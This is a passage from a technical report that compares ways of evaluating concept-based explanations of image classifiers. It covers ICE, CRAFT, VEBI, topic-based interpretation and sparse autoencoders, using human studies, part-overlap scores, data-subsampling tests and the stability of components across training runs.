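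People may also agree because they all make the same mistake, for example when a map highlights the wrong body part. Colin and colleagues also used CLIP to measure how well each description matched the image regions where the component was strongest. Descriptions for the six networks scored between 0.253 and 0.274, compared with 0.19 for descriptions paired with the wrong component's images. This check can catch a description that doesn't fit the highlighted regions, but not a misplaced map. Zhang and colleagues had no such check, so their study measures whether people use similar words, but not whether those words are right.

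### Predicting what the network will do

Zhang and colleagues call their matching task "task prediction", assuming that people who can predict a model's output understand how it works. But their participants predicted which component a region belonged to, not which class the network would choose.

Fel and colleagues did test this, using a benchmark that four of them had developed earlier. Participants studied images together with the network's predictions and an explanation, then predicted its decisions on new images. One network distinguished huskies from wolves and had learned a bias that participants could discover. The second classified leaves by features that are hard for non-experts to see. The third often confused two species of fox. This table gives the average accuracy over three sessions:

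| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Grad-CAM heatmaps | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| ACE | 71.0% | 78.6% | 47.0% |
| CRAFT, components only | 84.8% | 84.6% | 52.8% |
| CRAFT, components and maps | 94.5% | 86.1% | 52.2% |

With the images of huskies and wolves, CRAFT helped participants predict the network's decisions far more than any heatmap did, and adding maps of the components raised their accuracy by another ten points. This is the best evidence that people can use NMF components to anticipate a network's decisions. With the leaves, participants using the best heatmap method reached 85.0% accuracy, so CRAFT added very little. With the foxes, people who saw CRAFT's explanations did worse than those who saw none, and no other method gave a real improvement.

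A wrong prediction in this benchmark could mean that someone failed to recognise a component or misjudged its effect. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) describes a design that separates the two. Its 125 participants either looked at example images or first marked which concepts they saw in an image and then used the explanation to guess the network's output. The explanations contained 8, 16 or 32 concepts. The same design would suit ICE, whose explanations also add up weighted concepts, but participants would have to recognise components from prototypes instead of names.

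### Planted biases and an ICE-like explanation

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) used both planted concepts and human participants in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, which included an adapted version of ICE. They generated pictures of two imaginary animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of their legs. In borderline cases, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue. The shape of the blocks also varied with the animal, but only in pictures where the position of the legs already made the class clear. The background and the animal's posture were unrelated to the class.

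The researchers also changed one attribute at a time to check what the network had learned. Changing the legs reversed 41.7% of predictions, changing the colour 7.1%, the block shape 3.9% and the background 2.6%. Changes in shape moved the logit in a consistent direction, while changes in background moved it at random, although the two reversed similar percentages of predictions.

Participants rated each of five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the network. One group saw the components, a second saw only 50 pictures sorted by the network's logit, and a third saw counterfactuals, which are pictures altered to change the prediction. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and analysed 192 valid responses.

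| Attribute (correct answer) | Components | Sorted pictures | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs (relevant) | 45.8% | 85.9% | 100.0% |
| Colour (relevant) | 32.2% | 59.2% | 82.3% |
| Block shape (relevant) | 32.2% | 93.0% | 90.3% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 18.6% | 95.8% | 79.0% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 32.2% | 70.4% | 71.0% |
| All five | 32.2% | 80.8% | 84.5% |

People who saw the components scored below the 50% that guessing would give. More than 80% of them thought that the background mattered, and more than half thought that the legs did not.

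The result does not transfer directly to ICE. The network's activations included negative values, so Sixt and colleagues used a factorization without the non-negativity constraint, which removes the main reason to expect components to correspond to parts. They also took the components from layer 342 of 641, and component weights are not constant that far from the classifier. The five components they showed correlated only weakly with the logit (0.21 to 0.34), so even someone who understood them perfectly would have learned little about the prediction.

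One difficulty does carry over to ICE. A highlighted animal does not show whether the component responds to colour, shape or posture, because all three belong to the same blocks. One participant wrote that "it could be because of color, shape or rotation". Similarly, ICE's prototypes for a red component and a fur component would highlight the same regions in photographs of red foxes.

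## Tests against annotated parts and against smaller samples of data

Studies with human participants are slow and hard to repeat, so Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas designed two tests that don't need participants. In 2023, they compared explanation maps with outlines of body parts that people had drawn in advance. In 2024, they measured how much explanations change when a method learns from fewer images. Both studies compare topic-based interpretation with VEBI (Visual Explanation by Interpretation), a method that Oramas helped to develop.

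### VEBI: selecting channels instead of learning directions

Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars (2017) introduced VEBI in *Visual Explanation by Interpretation*. VEBI learns no new directions. It selects channels that already exist in the network, on the assumption that only a few of them matter for the task:

1. For each training image, compute the length of every channel's response (the root of its summed squares) in almost every layer. Scale the results within each layer, so that layers with many channels do not dominate.
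2. Find weights that predict the correct class labels from these numbers.
3. Limit the total size of each class's weights, which pushes most of them to zero. Keep the channels whose weights are not zero.
4. For a new image, multiply each kept channel's response by its weight for the predicted class, and draw heatmaps for the channels with the highest products.

Steps 2 and 3 together solve a problem known as the μ-lasso:

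minimize ‖XᵀW − Lᵀ‖², with Σ |w| ≤ μ for each class

X contains the channel responses of all images, L their correct labels and W the weights. A smaller μ leaves fewer channels.

The weights in W belong to a new linear model that predicts the labels, not to the network being explained. A channel that responds to grass can therefore get a high weight for "squirrel" even if the network's later layers don't use it. The extra network g in topic-based interpretation has the same weakness. In ICE, by contrast, the component weights come from the network's dense layer.

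In their survey *FICNN*, Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas describe ICE, unlike VEBI, as independent of image labels. The factorization itself uses no labels, but ICE still requires a set of images known to belong to the class it explains.

### Measuring overlap with labelled parts

The 2023 study used photographs of 70 bird species (CUB-70) and photographs of celebrities (CelebA). Both collections come with outlines of parts, such as the nose, lips, hair and skin of a face. Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas trained VGG19, DenseNet121 and ResNet50 on each collection. They compared VEBI, topic-based interpretation and ProtoPNet, but did not test ICE. ProtoPNet is a network that classifies by comparing position vectors with learned prototypes.

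For each image, they merged the strongest few maps into one heatmap. They then turned the heatmap into a black-and-white mask with a cut-off and compared the mask with every labelled part:

IoU = area in both the mask and the part / area in either

IoU (intersection over union) is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. Each mask got the name of the part it overlapped most. The final score for one method and one part, called the weighted average IoU, is

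score = sum of the method's IoUs for the part / number of masks for the part from all methods together

The score includes only masks whose IoU exceeds a set minimum. Suppose method A produces 30 such masks for "beak" with an average IoU of 0.4, and method B produces 10 with an average of 0.6. A scores 30 × 0.4 / 40 = 0.30 and B scores 10 × 0.6 / 40 = 0.15. B's masks fit beaks better, but A scores twice as high because it produces more beak masks. The score also depends on which other methods are compared, since a third method with its own beak masks would lower both results. It can therefore rank methods within one study but cannot be compared across studies.

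The cut-off also affects the results. Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas tried ten values, set either from a single heatmap or from a set of heatmaps that combine the same channels or topics. Using a set gave better overlap, which fits the earlier point about rescaling each image separately. Their final comparison used the best cut-off for each method and network. On five of the six networks, the best cut-off for topic-based interpretation was the lowest one tested, so an even lower one might have improved its scores.

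VEBI did best overall. Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas report that it beat both other methods on four of the six networks: DenseNet121 and ResNet50 trained on birds, and VGG19 and ResNet50 trained on faces. Topic-based interpretation did poorly on the birds and was competitive only on the faces. They conclude that this method suits coarse distinctions better than fine ones.

### Why the topic-based maps did worse on birds

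The two collections differ in how fine their classes are and in whether the largest regions of an image tend to have labels. In a close-up of a face, the largest regions are often skin and hair, which are both labelled, whereas the largest region in a photograph of a bird is often the background, which is not.

The way the maps were merged may have widened this difference. In their 2024 study, Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas merge the maps with the highest sums. If they did the same in 2023, a foliage topic with a value of 1 at 30 positions (a sum of 30) would rank above a beak topic with a value of 5 at two positions (a sum of 10). The merged map would mostly show foliage, even if the beak topic matched the beak exactly.

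VEBI had an advantage in this comparison. To make the comparison possible, Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas restricted VEBI to the last convolutional layer and drew its maps with Grad-CAM, which uses the gradient of the predicted class's score. The prediction therefore affected VEBI's maps twice, through the choice of channels and through the gradient. The topic maps were products of activations and topics, with no information about which topics had raised the score. This difference, rather than better features, may explain some of VEBI's lead.

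The number of topics is a less likely explanation for the poor overlap between the bird topics and the labelled parts. Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas used 20 topics for the faces, which had only two classes, and 300 for the birds. They chose these numbers so that the accuracy recovered from the topics came close to that of the original networks, so the bird topics preserved the classification well.

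### What overlap can and cannot show

Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas found that the maps with the lowest overlap highlighted the background for both birds and faces, including leaves and plants in the bird images. The test counts such maps as failures, but a network may well use foliage to recognise a species that lives in trees. If so, a map of the foliage would be a correct explanation even though its IoU would be zero.

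Oramas and colleagues had made this objection themselves in 2017, criticising tests that score explanations by how well they cover the object, because such tests ignore features of the surrounding scene. They instead built an8Flower, a set of artificial images in which they controlled the feature that distinguishes the classes and so knew which region an explanation should highlight. This approach is closer to the planted shapes of Yeh and colleagues than to CUB-70's outlines of bird parts, which show where a beak is but not whether the classification depends on it.

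Low overlap can have other causes. Suppose one topic exactly matches a bird's head, another exactly matches its tail, and the two parts have equal area. The merged mask covers both, so its IoU with each part is 0.5. With three such topics, it would be 0.33. A feature such as "striped" may spread over several parts without filling any of them. The map may also be slightly misplaced, for the reasons given earlier.

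High overlap is easier to interpret, but it is also weak evidence that a topic affects the prediction, because a topic can match beaks perfectly and have no effect on the class. As with Peeky and Stretchy, the highlighted region does not show whether the topic responds to shape or colour.

Overlap with annotated parts is more useful for checking component names. If someone calls a component "beak" and its map rarely overlaps a beak, the name is doubtful. This check should score each component's map separately, without merging several first.

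### Learning from 5% to 50% of the images

In a 2024 study, Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas applied ICE, topic-based interpretation and VEBI to VGG19, ResNet18 and ResNet50, all trained on ImageNet. They wanted to save computing time, which grows in proportion to the number of images for all three methods, so they ran each method on 5%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of the training images and compared the results with those from the full set.

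Choosing the images at random worked about as well as two more elaborate methods, so those methods seem to bring little benefit here. One took images whose distance from the class average was close to the median distance, and the other used a graph of similar images to pick a varied selection.

The first test measured accuracy. For ICE and topic-based interpretation, the classifier predicted the class from the interpretation maps instead of the activation maps. With 5% of the images, accuracy differed from the full-data result by an average of 3.4 percentage points for ICE and 10.93 for topic-based interpretation. For VEBI, the difference was 7 points.

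It makes sense that ICE needs few images. With ResNet-50, 5% of a class is about 64 photographs, which still give 3,136 position vectors from which to learn a small number of components. Topic-based interpretation also has to train g, which can have tens of millions of weights. If g was part of this test, as seems likely, the larger difference may come from a poorly trained g rather than poor topics. Learning the topics from 5% of the images and then training g on all of them would test this.

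VEBI's figure can't be ranked with the other two because it comes from a different kind of test. For VEBI, Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas set the selected channels to zero and measured how far accuracy fell. A large fall is good, because it means the selected channels mattered. The 7 points are the difference between two results of this test, while the other two figures are differences between results of rebuilding the network's activations.

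### Why ICE became more accurate with less data

ICE's accuracy rose as the number of images fell. Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas suspect that NMF is the cause. According to a survey they cite, NMF is accurate on small datasets but gets worse on large ones.

This may be right, but it is incomplete. A few components can fit 64 photographs more closely than 1,280. However, the test used new photographs, and components from a larger sample should normally rebuild those at least as well. The algorithm may have stopped further from the best solution when the matrix was larger.

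Another possible explanation is that accuracy rose even though the reconstruction got worse. If the researchers rebuilt each image from the components of its correct class, the components already contained information about the right answer. A cruder reconstruction could then have made unusual images more like typical members of their class, which would correct some of the network's mistakes but lower fidelity. Measuring agreement with the network's original predictions would help to separate these explanations.

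### Measuring how much the maps change

The second test compared the interpretation maps directly. For each class, Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas computed one set of maps from the full-data components and another from the components learned on a subset. They looked for the transformation that best aligned the two sets, measured the remaining angle, and averaged it over all classes. An angle of 0 means the aligned maps are identical.

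This table gives the average angle, in radians, over the random samples of 10% to 50%:

| Network | VEBI | ICE | Topic-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.017 | 0.504 | 1.17 |
| ResNet18 | 0.033 | 0.637 | 1.05 |
| ResNet50 | 0.003 | 0.607 | 1.13 |

On VGG19, these angles are about 1°, 29° and 67°. Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas conclude that VEBI is the most robust to the amount of data and topic-based interpretation the least. Consistent with this ranking, ICE's example heatmaps highlighted similar regions whichever sample they came from, while the topic-based ones did not.

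### Why the three angles are not comparable

The following objections to the comparison are this report's analysis, not findings of the study. The angle measures something different for each method because each method has a different kind of interpretation map.

VEBI's maps are the network's own channels, so if VEBI selects the same channel from 10% of the images as from all of them, the two maps are identical. Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas mention this when they explain why they show only the channels that differ. VEBI's angle therefore mainly reflects how often it selects the same channels. A method that always selected the same 20 channels, regardless of the data, would get a perfect score. Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas also averaged the angle over all layers in which both selections contained at least one channel, although the selections differed most in the deeper layers.

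ICE's maps are reconstructions of the same activation maps, whatever components it learns, so two good reconstructions must resemble each other even if their components differ. A small angle between them is therefore evidence that the reconstruction is stable, but not that the explanation is. In the earlier example with two positions, the angle between any two of the three explanations would be zero, although they disagreed on whether "grass" counts for or against the class.

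Topic maps have no such common target. Each is the product of the activations with one topic, and two sets of topics can preserve the classification equally well while pointing in different directions. The angle between topic maps therefore comes closer to measuring whether the learned directions changed, which is a harder test than ICE's.

Even this measure misses some changes, because the alignment may rotate the maps. Suppose one run finds topics for ear and grass, and another finds "ear plus grass" and "ear minus grass". Apart from a constant factor, a rotation and reflection turn the first pair of maps into the second, so the angle would be zero, even though a person reading the two explanations would find them very different.

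Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas also fitted the methods to 95% of the images. The angles to the full-data results were already close to these values when only 20% of the images were used, which they take as a sign that small samples are enough. But if topics from 95% of the images are nearly as far from the full-data topics as those from 20%, missing data cannot be the main reason for the distance. For samples between 10% and 50%, the angle for topics on VGG19 had a mean of 1.17 and a standard deviation of only 0.03. Much of the distance may be the difference between any two training runs, which could be measured by running the method twice on the full dataset with different random starts.

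A fairer comparison would match the components of two runs one to one and measure how similar each pair is, as the five-measure comparison of NMF, k-means and PCA did. For ICE, one could also compare the weights within each pair to see whether a component that counts against the class in one run also does so in the other.

### Do components change from run to run?

Since 2025, researchers have studied this mostly with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) ran each method four times with different random seeds on the same activations from DINOv2, a vision transformer. They matched the components of different runs one to one and averaged the cosine similarity of the pairs, so a score of 1 means identical components. They saw a similar trend when they changed 5% or 10% of the data instead of the seed.

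They also proposed a remedy. In an archetypal SAE, every component must be a weighted average of real activations, or in practice of 32,000 k-means centres. The relaxed version, RA-SAE, allows a small deviation:

D = WC + Λ

The rows of D are the components, and the rows of C are the centres. Each row of W contains non-negative weights that add up to 1. Λ is the deviation, whose size has a fixed limit.

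The last column of the table comes from a separate test with planted objects. The researchers made 12 sets of collages, each set using 9 to 20 objects and each collage showing four of them. They gave every method as many components as the set had objects and measured how accurately the best component for each object detected it.

| Method (DINOv2) | Similarity between runs | Variance explained by the reconstruction | Accuracy on planted objects |
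|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE (keeps only the largest coefficients) | 0.542 | 89.5% | 81.4% |
| Semi-NMF | 0.925 | 67.4% | 83.0% |
| Convex-NMF (components are mixtures of data points) | 0.933 | 55.5% | 76.5% |
| RA-SAE | 0.927 | 89.3% | 94.5% |

The two relatives of NMF were far more stable than the ordinary SAE, which is encouraging for ICE. But they were no better at finding the planted objects. A method can return nearly the same components in every run and still mix the objects together. An accuracy of 83% is modest, because if all objects are equally common, always answering "absent" is right 56% of the time with 9 objects and 80% with 20.

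### When stability comes from the starting point

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, showed that archetypal SAEs are stable because all runs begin from the same k-means centres. Their components are identical before training starts, so agreement at the end shows only that the runs did not diverge during training.

They tested this on DINOv2 activations from photographs of rabbits. The table shows the distance between the components of two runs, where 0 means identical:

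| SAE | Distance between runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 |
| Ordinary, same shared start | 0.068 |

An ordinary SAE with the shared start was more stable than the archetypal one, so the archetypal constraint was not needed for stability. In a language model, when archetypal SAEs had different random starts, the distance between runs fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 during training, while ordinary SAEs reached 0.17. The constraint therefore slowed the runs' convergence with each other. The evidence is limited to one class of images and one layer of one language model, with fixed training settings.

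Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, where runs agree at the end of training, from stabilization, where runs with different starting points move towards the same solution. Only stabilization is evidence that the data determine the components.

The same distinction applies to NMF. *FACE* starts from a fixed decomposition of the activations, partly to improve stability, so repeated runs on the same data would begin at the same point. *CPG-PAD* (2026), a study on detecting fake faces held up to a camera, used semi-NMF and compared its components across three settings with three random seeds each. The average similarity was 97.1% for the five best-matched components and 84.4% for all 15, against 5.5% for a random baseline. *CPG-PAD* acknowledges that the seeds added no variation, because its semi-NMF always starts from the same k-means solution. The comparison therefore shows that the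 components stay similar when the settings change, but it didn't test different starting points.

Cosine similarity can also make components look more stable than they are. Activations often share a large average, and any two vectors close to it point in similar directions. For DINOv2, Brzozowski and Chung found an average similarity of 0.298 between different k-means centres, which dropped to about zero once they subtracted the average activation. ICE cannot subtract the average because its input must be non-negative. Its components also have no negative entries, so their similarity can never be below zero. A similarity of 0.5 between two runs would be weaker evidence of stability for ICE than for a method that centres its activations. The similarity between unrelated components would be a better baseline than zero.

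### Which components are likely to return

*Nonnegative matrix factorization and the principle of the common cause* (2025) split a collection of face photographs into two halves, added noise to one, and ran plain NMF on each with the same random seed. The two halves gave similar components when there were few, but the similarity gradually disappeared as the number rose to 72. Different seeds also gave different solutions on the same data. The components came from pixels rather than a CNN's activations, but the results suggest that ICE would be more repeatable with ten components than with 50.

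*Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025) trained five SAEs with 4,096 components each on a model for images and text. The components that carried the most activation were the most stable. They were almost identical across random seeds and changed little when the mix of images and text in the training data changed.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the language model GPT-2 and checked how often each component reappeared. On average, a component had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. Most reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The stable components carried most of the information the model needed for its predictions, and removing a set of them did more damage than removing four times as many unstable ones.

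The unstable components differed individually from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of the activation space each time, so they were not simply noise. The SAEs divided that region differently in each run. The angle used in the 2024 study might not detect this kind of change, because a rotation may turn one division into the other.

There is less evidence for CNNs. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues compared SAEs that allowed 8, 16 or 32 active components per position in DenseNet-121. The similarity was 0.76 in an earlier block and 0.70 in the last one. The SAEs differed in their settings as well as their training runs, so these figures do not measure the effect of repeating the training alone.
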